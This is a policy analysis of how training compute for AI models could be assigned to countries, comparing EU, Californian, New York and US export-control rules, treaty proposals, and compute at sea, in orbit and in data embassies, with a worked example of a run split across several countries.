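The gap between pooled runs and the largest commercial models is far wider. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. This implies that the largest ordinary runs used several times 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute had been growing about 20-fold a year for pooled runs and fivefold for the largest ordinary runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years.

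Epoch AI doubts that pooled networks can find enough chips to keep up that pace. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project of its kind, simulates proteins and peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, a network could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is more than 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, but well below that used for the largest models of 2025. Networks that pay participants could grow larger, as Bitcoin's has. The network behind Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter run in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

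### One company's campuses and pooled networks

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes training runs that a large company spreads across its own sites from runs that a community carries out by pooling computing power over the internet. This distinction matters more than the number of sites for identifying a responsible country.

Large companies may need to link their sites because one site may not have enough electricity for the biggest runs. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that power and cooling limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect regions. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several data centres, and in 2025 Microsoft linked new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia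 for joint training.

These runs usually still have one home country. Microsoft's two sites are both in the United States, as are the four regions in Google's experiment. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. In Europe, where countries are smaller, a network of that length would almost certainly cross borders. Even then, one company would control every site and could report how much of the computing each had done.

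A pooled run has no operator who knows which countries its chips are in. Anyone with suitable chips could join the Covenant-72B run without approval. Software called Gauntlet scored each participant's updates and selected which to use, while a blockchain, a shared public ledger, kept track of the participants. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants from registration numbers on the ledger, but a number can change owners. The ledger can show that a participant contributed to a round, but not which country the chips were in.

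Counting the FLOP is also harder. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the software used only 16.9 of those updates. The total of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP covers only the training that went into the model. If the unused updates took as much work as the others, the chips performed about 44% more, or 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A government that capped training compute would have to decide which figure to count. Fuel doesn't have this ambiguity, because burning it releases CO2 whether or not the cargo arrives.

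The country where Covenant AI is established could still answer for the whole run, because Covenant AI designed it, released the model and published the results. Assigning a whole run to the developer's country becomes harder if the network no longer depends on its founders. BlockEden.xyz describes the planned trillion-parameter run as a bet that the network's system of rewards matters more than the people who built it. If that proves true, it might be unclear which organisation directed that run.

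Splitting a training run generally makes it harder to see. A government can notice a very large data centre because it needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and thousands of scarce chips. If the work is split evenly across ten countries, each government sees only a tenth of it, and someone has to add up the parts. Epoch AI observes that many proposals for regulating AI assume frontier training will stay in a few large facilities. That assumption holds for now, because large companies can afford efficient data centres and have little reason to train over the public internet.

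### Data centres at sea

The law usually assigns a state even to chips on a ship, on the sea floor or in a satellite. The more common difficulty is that this state knows little about the computation or has little power to control it. The table lists some projects of this kind and the status their backers last announced.

| Facility | Status | State named by law |
|---|---|---|
| Nautilus barge in Stockton, California | Opened in 2021 | United States |
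| Microsoft's underwater capsule off Orkney | Test, 2018 to 2020 | Britain |
| Underwater data centres off Hainan and Shanghai | Built, with the first in commercial use since 2023 | China |
| Floating data centre of MOL and Kinetics | Announced in 2025 for 2027 | Flag state, and the port state while moored |
| Starcloud-1 satellite | Test, launched in November 2025 | United States |
| Google's Project Suncatcher | Two test satellites announced for early 2027 | Probably the United States |
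| SpaceX's orbital data centres | Application for up to a million satellites, January 2026 | Probably the United States |
| Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg | In use, under a 2017 agreement | Luxembourg, with immunity for Estonia |
| Saudi Arabia's foreign data hubs | Draft law, April 2025 | Saudi Arabia, with foreign law for some data |

All the sea projects in the table are close to land. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from its shore, including over the sea floor. A seawater-cooled data centre on the sea floor off Shanghai is therefore under Chinese sovereignty, just as one in the city is.

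Farther out, jurisdiction depends on what the facility is. Up to 200 nautical miles from shore, the coastal state has jurisdiction over artificial islands and over installations used for economic purposes. A ship in the same waters is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state. Lawyers could disagree about whether a ship moored for years as a data centre has become an installation, and two states could then claim jurisdiction over it. On the high seas, only the flag state normally has jurisdiction. A fixed platform there that flies no flag would fall into a legal gap, because the convention permits such structures but doesn't clearly establish whose law applies on them. None of the projects in the table would be of this kind.

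A ship could hold enough chips for a substantial training run. MOL, a Japanese shipping company, and Kinetics, part of the Turkish powership group Karpowership, plan to convert a ship to provide at least 20 megawatts for computing. A rack like Marin's draws about 130 kilowatts, so the ship could hold more than 100 of them after allowing for cooling. At the same efficiency, it could repeat Marin's three-month run in under two weeks.

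The convention requires a flag state to exercise effective control over its ships in "administrative, technical and social matters". Flag states have surveyors who check hulls, engines and fuel records but have no experience of checking training runs. Owners can also pick a flag of convenience. While the ship is moored, the port state is better placed, because it can send inspectors aboard and may supply the power and data connection. It loses that advantage if the ship generates its own electricity offshore and communicates by satellite.

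### Data centres in orbit

Training in orbit has so far been a demonstration. Starcloud, an American company, launched a satellite with one NVIDIA H100 chip in November 2025 and used it to train a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Even at that peak, the satellite would need almost 90 years to complete Marin's run. In May 2025 Chinese organisations launched twelve satellites that process data in orbit, but they are meant to run models and analyse images rather than train large models.

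The larger plans are still announcements. Google wants to fly groups of satellites close enough together to exchange data by laser, which would give them the fast links that ordinary training needs. SpaceX has applied to the American communications regulator for permission to operate satellites, but the application includes little about when they would exist or whether they would train models.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that has a space object on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it. Article VI makes states responsible for their companies' space activities, which they must authorise and continuously supervise. These rules apply to satellites even though no country owns the orbit.

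More than one state may be entitled to register a satellite. Under a 1975 convention, the choice is limited to launching states. These include the state that launches the satellite, the state that arranges the launch and the state whose territory or facility is used. If a company in Luxembourg bought a launch from Florida, Luxembourg and the United States would have to agree which of them registers the satellite. Some satellites are never registered, but Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty still assigns responsibility to the state whose nationals carry out the activity.

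The state of registry has legal authority over the satellite but can't send an inspector to it, so it relies on the operator's reports and on any conditions it set before launch. Unlike a ship, a satellite has no port where a second government could check it. It does need a launch site, radio frequencies and ground stations, and the governments that license these could ask about its computing. They might not learn much, because a satellite that already has its training data needs to send very little back until the run is finished.

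### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of computers in one country that another government controls, with legal protection similar to an embassy's. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in a government data centre in Luxembourg, and Monaco has a similar arrangement there. Estonia and Monaco use these facilities to store data and keep public services running after an attack or disaster at home, not to train large models.

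Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is still Luxembourg's territory, just as an ordinary embassy remains the territory of its host country. But under the two countries' 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent. A rule based on territory would therefore count a training run there as Luxembourg's, even though only Estonia could inspect it freely.

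Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would extend the idea to commercial computing. It describes three kinds of data centre, or hub. A foreign government would use the first kind itself. A private operator would run the second under the laws of a foreign country that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In the third, a Saudi provider would host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign country. The draft is mainly about who may demand access to data, and those rules would not necessarily cover limits on training compute. An agreement for a particular hub could settle who counts the compute. If it did not, the Saudi government might have to ask a foreign government how the chips were being used, even though it supplied the land and the electricity.

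## Which country do AI rules hold responsible for training compute?

The AI rules now in force hold companies responsible for training compute, and no government keeps a national account of it. The EU and California place duties on developers of models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The United States requires licences for advanced AI chips, depending on where the chips go and where the customer has its headquarters. Each of these laws works partly like an assignment rule, because it includes a test of whether a run falls under a government's authority.

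One run can meet several of these tests. Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in Narvik and sold access to it in Berlin and New York. From January the company would have duties under EU, Californian and New York law, each based on the full 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This overlap causes little trouble while the duties are to test models and publish safety plans. But if the EU and the United States each had a yearly compute allowance, the run would use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of each.

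### The EU: where the model is offered

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The provider can contest this presumption but must supply the evidence.

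Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10²³ FLOP) and Marin (2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) fall between the two thresholds. The largest models of 2025 exceeded the higher one more than tenfold.

These duties apply once someone places the model on the EU market, for example by offering it through an app, a cloud service or a download. They apply wherever the provider is established and wherever the chips are located. If INF Tech trained a model in Jakarta and sold access to it in Berlin, it would have to comply, while a French company that trained a model in Paris and sold it only in Japan generally would not. The act follows EU product law, under which a toy sold in Berlin has to meet the same standards whether it was made in Germany or China. The EU has power over foreign providers because it controls its own market, much as it has power over foreign airlines because it controls its own airports.

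The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A cloud company that only rents out the chips is not the provider. If several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, so for Covenant-72B it would probably be Covenant AI rather than the 70 or more participants. A developer outside the EU can avoid these duties by clearly excluding use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider.

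#### What the provider adds up

Providers can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, or by multiplying the rented chips' theoretical maximum compute by the share of peak speed they achieved. That share was about 17.5% for Marin. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the provider adds up the compute used for pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic training data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it merges several models, it includes the compute used to train each of them. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

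A provider can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one. A company could train a parent with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, keep it off the EU market, and sell a smaller model there that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the compute for generating the parent's outputs. The smaller model would be below the threshold, so the company would not have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. The Commission could still classify the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

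The guidelines also affect how to count the updates that Covenant-72B's software received but didn't use. For models without systemic risk, only compute that directly changed the parameters counts, which gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. For the systemic-risk test, the guidelines' treatment of discarded samples suggests that a provider might have to include discarded updates too, which would raise Covenant-72B's total to about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

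A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Providers must estimate the compute before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the EU's court makes the final decision on what the act means. EU lawmakers amended the act in 2026 to simplify it and reduce overlaps with other laws, and the changes have applied since 27 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

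### California and New York: the developer and its revenue

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it applies to any developer that "trained or initiated the training" of a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those for later fine-tuning. The word "initiated" makes a developer responsible for a run it starts on rented chips in another company's data centre.

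Most of the duties fall only on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Legislators first set this threshold at $100 million and raised it to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the revenue of affiliates counts too. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue is therefore a large developer if its parent company earns $2 billion. But if a pooled network with hardly any revenue trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, its coordinator would have only the lighter duties.

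New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced these criteria with California's definition. The state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

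New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It would cover a model that a Californian company trained in Iowa if the company made it available in New York. This resembles the EU's market test, but New York's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. A large developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it everywhere has systemic-risk duties for that model in the EU but no duties for it under either state law.

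### American export controls: destination and headquarters

Export controls apply when someone sells or moves the chips, before any training starts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It sorts countries into groups, and moving a country to a different group can make exports there easier even if the chips and their use stay the same. In July 2026, for example, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates to a favoured group, which made more licence exemptions available for exports there.

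The buyer's headquarters also matters. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this applies even if the buyer is located elsewhere, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Jakarta counts as Chinese. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exports of certain chips to China itself but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers in other countries.

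#### The country quotas of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is the closest any government has come to a national account of AI compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), as the rule is formally titled, set a quota of advanced chips for most countries. The United States and 18 other favoured destinations, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, faced no cap. China and other embargoed countries remained largely barred from receiving the chips.

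BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The quota was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Training models at 40% of peak speed, that many H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough for one or two of the largest runs of 2025.

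Chips sent to a host country counted towards its quota, whoever rented them. However, data centre operators from favoured countries could apply for a "universal" authorisation, one of two kinds that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. Chips they installed abroad under it did not use up the host's quota. Instead, each company could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one quota country. If Microsoft had installed chips in Poland under this authorisation, they would have counted towards Microsoft's limit rather than Poland's quota.

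In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

#### Renting chips from abroad

Until then, the headquarters rule did not cover renting chips. INF Tech would have needed a licence to buy 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, but it could rent them from Indosat without one. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

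The rule that BIS issued in November goes much further. It aims to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country.

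The threshold is low enough that 300 chips like those in Marin's racks, each with a TPP of about 40,000, reach it. The Jakarta chips total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". If INF Tech still uses most of the Jakarta chips, this requirement applies to Indosat.

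Two parts of the rule cover training runs that are hard to assign to one place. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked and work as a unit, so a cloud company can't avoid needing a licence by spreading a Chinese customer's work over three such sites with 200 chips each. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence before it starts renting capacity above the threshold to a Chinese customer.

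The rule limits capacity rather than training compute. Marin's 792 chips performed 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so 300 similar chips could perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in three months and about 4 × 10²⁴ in a year. The threshold is the same whether the customer trains a model or uses an existing one to answer users' questions.

The November rule also combines the destination and headquarters tests. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States. A supplier would need a licence to make another delivery to Indosat in Jakarta, but might only have to report a delivery to Microsoft there. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

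### Proposals for an international cap

Published treaty proposals would cap the compute of each training run rather than each country's total. Under such a cap, governments would not have to add up compute by country, but they would still have to find every large run and agree on who may stop it.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft treaty that would ban developing AI systems anywhere with more than an agreed amount of compute. It would commit governments to negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban. It would also protect whistleblowers, which would help if a training run were hidden or split among sites that each looked harmless.

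A more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose two thresholds:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and the authorities monitor the run.

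Under these limits, Covenant-72B would have needed approval and Marin would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low on purpose, because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model and because better algorithms achieve more with the same FLOP. They would also restrict some AI research for the second reason.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which other powerful countries could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Governments would find existing chips through compulsory reports, sales records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence. They would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

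The threshold applies to a run's total FLOP, so splitting the run between Norway and Indonesia should not allow it to use more compute. To enforce this, the technical body would have to match records from the two sites. The 16-chip limit helps with pooled runs such as Covenant-72B, in which each participant needed at least eight B200s. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so every participant would have been in a monitored facility.

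Smaller groups of chips would remain outside the system. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred such groups working together over the internet, with no loss of efficiency, could reach 10²⁴ in 18 days. Inspectors would then have to rely on network traffic, informants or intelligence to find the run.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, countries outside the coalition would get no allowance or exemption. Coalition members would cut off these countries' supply of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and impose sanctions and visa bans if necessary. As a last resort, they would disrupt a dangerous project. A developer would therefore struggle to avoid the rules by moving to a non-member country, provided that the United States and China both enforce the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political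 will for the proposal does not yet exist.

### Limits on ability instead of compute

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

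This approach doesn't require anyone to assign compute to a country, because a model's test results don't depend on where the developer trained it. It still requires developers to agree to the tests, or a government with authority over them to make the tests mandatory.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next

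If a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model.

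Compute has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before a training run begins, as EU law requires, whereas a model's abilities can be tested only after it is trained. Forecasts from smaller models can give some earlier indication of those abilities, but an unexpected jump would show up only in the trained model.

### Military and national security use

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. Because the use must be exclusive, the Act still covers the commercial version of a model that a company sells to both an army and the public. The article refers to systems rather than models, but a model that a defence ministry trains for itself would normally fall outside the Act anyway, because nobody places it on the market.

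California has no such blanket exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. American export controls restrict what other countries can obtain, but do not limit what the Pentagon trains on chips in the United States.

If a compute cap is meant to assure rival governments that nobody has a secret project, a military exemption would be a much larger loophole than it was for bunker fuel. Military fuel is a modest share of all fuel, but a government could move its most advanced training run into a defence programme, and that could be the run other governments feared most.

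The table shows whom each rule or proposal holds responsible, and what brings a run or a chip within its reach.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it measures | Party responsible | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Training compute, above 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk | Provider, usually the developer | Offering the model in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, and revenue | Developer | Training the model or initiating its training |
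| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, and revenue | Developer | Developing, deploying or operating the model in New York |
| US chip licences | In force | Chip performance | Exporter | Destination, or headquarters of the buyer or its parent |
| US remote-access rule | In force, open for comment | Computing capacity above 12 million TPP | Exporter or data centre operator | Headquarters of the customer or its parent |
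| AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly rescinded | Chips per country | Exporter, within the host country's quota | Destination, with exceptions by headquarters |
| Miotti's treaty | Proposed in 2023 | Compute per AI system | Developer | None, the cap is global |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Proposed in 2025 | Training compute per run, and chips per site | Developer and operator of the chips | None, the ban is meant to apply everywhere |
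| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposed in November 2026 | Ability of the model | AI company | The company's agreement |

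## How would each assignment rule work for training compute?

For a cap on each training run, the most workable rule is probably to assign the whole run to the developer's country and use reports from host countries as a check. Assigning compute only to host countries would give inspectors better access to the chips, but a developer could hide a breach by splitting the run between countries. Governments discussed the eight options of 1996 for fuel, not compute, so this conclusion and the table's pairings and judgements are inferences.

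| Option for fuel, 1996 | Nearest rule for compute | Can the country charged stop a run? | Easiest way to avoid the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assignment | No country | – | – |
| In proportion to national emissions | Every country, by its share of the world's computing | Only on its own territory | None |
| Where the fuel is sold | Country where the chips are sold | Before delivery, but rarely later | Resell the chips abroad |
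| Carrier's country | Country of the cloud company, the chip owner or the registration | Yes, if the company obeys | Change provider or re-register |
| Ship's departure or destination | No good equivalent | – | – |
| Cargo's departure or destination | Country of the users | No, it can only restrict the finished model | Keep the model in-house |
| Cargo owner's country | Developer's country | Yes, if the developer obeys | Set up a subsidiary abroad |
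| National space | Host country | Yes, by cutting the power | Split the run between countries |

Researchers have drawn some of these distinctions for other purposes. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Hawkins and colleagues that separates control over computing into three levels: the territory where it happens, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) starts from two principles of international law. A state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Several governments can therefore claim jurisdiction over the same data centre.

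Training compute has no good equivalent of a ship's route because the computing doesn't travel, although the data and the finished model may. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to bring the trained models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). A rule based on departure and destination would assign that run to China. But developers usually send data over a network and can store copies in several countries, so a training run rarely has a clear departure point and destination.

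### Shares, sales and users

Assigning training compute to countries in proportion to their share of the world's computing has the same strength and weakness as the proportional rule for fuel. Developers could not avoid having their compute counted by moving to another country. But if a country with 1% of the world's computing stopped a training run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its territory, its assigned total would fall by only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

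Assigning training compute to the country where the chips are sold only loosely matches the rule for fuel. A tonne of fuel burns once, usually within weeks of the sale, while a chip can be used for many training runs over several years. The country of sale would therefore be responsible for runs that nobody had planned when the chips were sold.

The sales data are also an unreliable guide to where chips end up and who uses them. In the *Segment Information* section of its accounts, NVIDIA lists revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and warns that the end customer and the delivery address may be elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a company that only assembles servers. Some chips are then smuggled to other countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with more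 than $3 billion of chips having reached China this way through Malaysia.

Assigning training compute to the users' countries would happen too late, because a developer doesn't know who will use a model until it has trained it. A popular model also has users almost everywhere. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. If a company keeps a powerful model for its own research, the model has no outside users, so the rule assigns the training run to no country, even though other governments might particularly want to know about it. The EU's market test also misses such runs.

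### The companies that own and rent out the chips

Public data on chip owners are fairly good. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, can be traced to the company that owns them. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to the buildings that house them, but that figure comes from a survey of large sites. Governments with access to building permits and electricity records could locate more.

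An ownership rule would assign most of the world's compute to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. A location rule would assign the United States a smaller share, about 54% according to a market estimate that Richardson and colleagues cite, though the two figures come from different surveys.

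Assigning training compute to the cloud company's country would give a similar result. Richardson and colleagues found that, of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, American companies operate 18%, which account for 48% of the investment. Companies from the host country operate projects that account for only 11% of the investment. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%, so a government relying on public information would not know which country to assign that share to. The data end in 2024, and investment is only a rough substitute for computing capacity.

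The United States could enforce such a rule through a few companies. But if the country had a national compute budget, foreign customers would use part of it. American cloud companies would then have a reason to turn those customers away, and the customers could rent from companies in other countries.

Ownership can also be hard to determine. Epoch AI points out that an AI company may own a data centre jointly with its developer or with outside investors, often through a company set up for that purpose. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to others. In such an arrangement, the chips' owner and the two cloud companies could all be in different countries.

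Registration is the weakest basis because a customer can change it through paperwork, much as a ship can change its flag and keep its route. According to Tom's Hardware, a Chinese AI company rented chips in a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian provider asked its customer to register in Malaysia instead. The training would still take place in Malaysia for the same Chinese company.

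### An invented run in two countries and at sea

In this invented example, a developer in country C trains a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips rented from a cloud company in country D. Half of the computing takes place in country A, 30% in country B and 20% on a platform at sea that no state supervises. An international agreement caps each training run at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table shows how much each country would be charged, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

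| Rule | A | B | C | D | Unassigned | Does any country's account exceed 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host country | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | No |
| Developer's country | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, C's |
| Cloud company's country | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | Yes, D's |
| Half developer's, half host country | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 | No |
| No assignment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | No |

The run is 50% over the cap whichever rule applies. Under the host-country rule, A and B could both truthfully report that they had stayed within the cap. Splitting the compute between developer and host also hides the breach, though it may look like a fair compromise and the EU divides the emissions from long voyages in a similar way.

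Assigning the compute at sea to a country would not necessarily reveal the breach. If B took responsibility for the platform, its account would rise to 3.0 and all 6.0 units would be assigned, but no country would be above 4.0. Assigning compute to the cloud company's country reveals the breach only because the developer used a single provider. If two providers from different countries each supplied half, each country would be assigned 3.0 and that rule would miss the breach too.

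### Add up the run before comparing it with the cap

Emissions are different because the climate responds to their total. Suppose governments accept national limits that add up to 100 million tonnes of CO2 and assign every tonne to exactly one country. If every country meets its limit, the total can't exceed 100 million tonnes, whichever assignment rule they use. The choice of rule still affects who pays and who has a reason to cheat.

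A cap on each run offers no such protection if governments compare separate national shares with it. The largest run that could then go unnoticed is:

number of countries sharing the run × cap per run

If each country applied a cap of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP only to the compute used on its territory, a training run split across ten countries could use up to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the intended limit. The finished model's capabilities depend on all of its training, wherever the chips were. Governments therefore have to add up the compute for the whole run and compare the total with the cap before deciding which of them must act.

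*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports the technical part of this argument. It warns that judging one data centre at a time is imprecise, because a developer could replace a site of 100,000 H100 chips with twenty sites of 5,000. Even if splitting the training run made it 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

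The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits whole training runs. In Article IV, each government promises not to exceed the threshold and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. In the invented example, this wording could bind C because of the developer, D because of the cloud company, and A and B because of the chips. Article IV has no rule for which of them should act first.

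This overlap does little harm under a per-run cap. If all four governments recorded the full 6.0, each would see the breach and any of them could try to stop the run. The accounts would add up to 24.0, but enforcing a per-run cap doesn't require that total.

#### What belongs to one run

A developer could also divide a run over time or between organisations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that developers count and itemise all the compute a project uses, but leave out the compute used to create open resources that already existed. Under this exclusion, a small company does not have to count the compute someone else used to train a public model.

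Under an international cap, the same exclusion would open a loophole. One developer could train a model with 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and release it, and a second could train it further with another 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each developer would be under the cap, but the final model would have used 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues partly address this by setting a stricter limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that already exist when their agreement takes effect.

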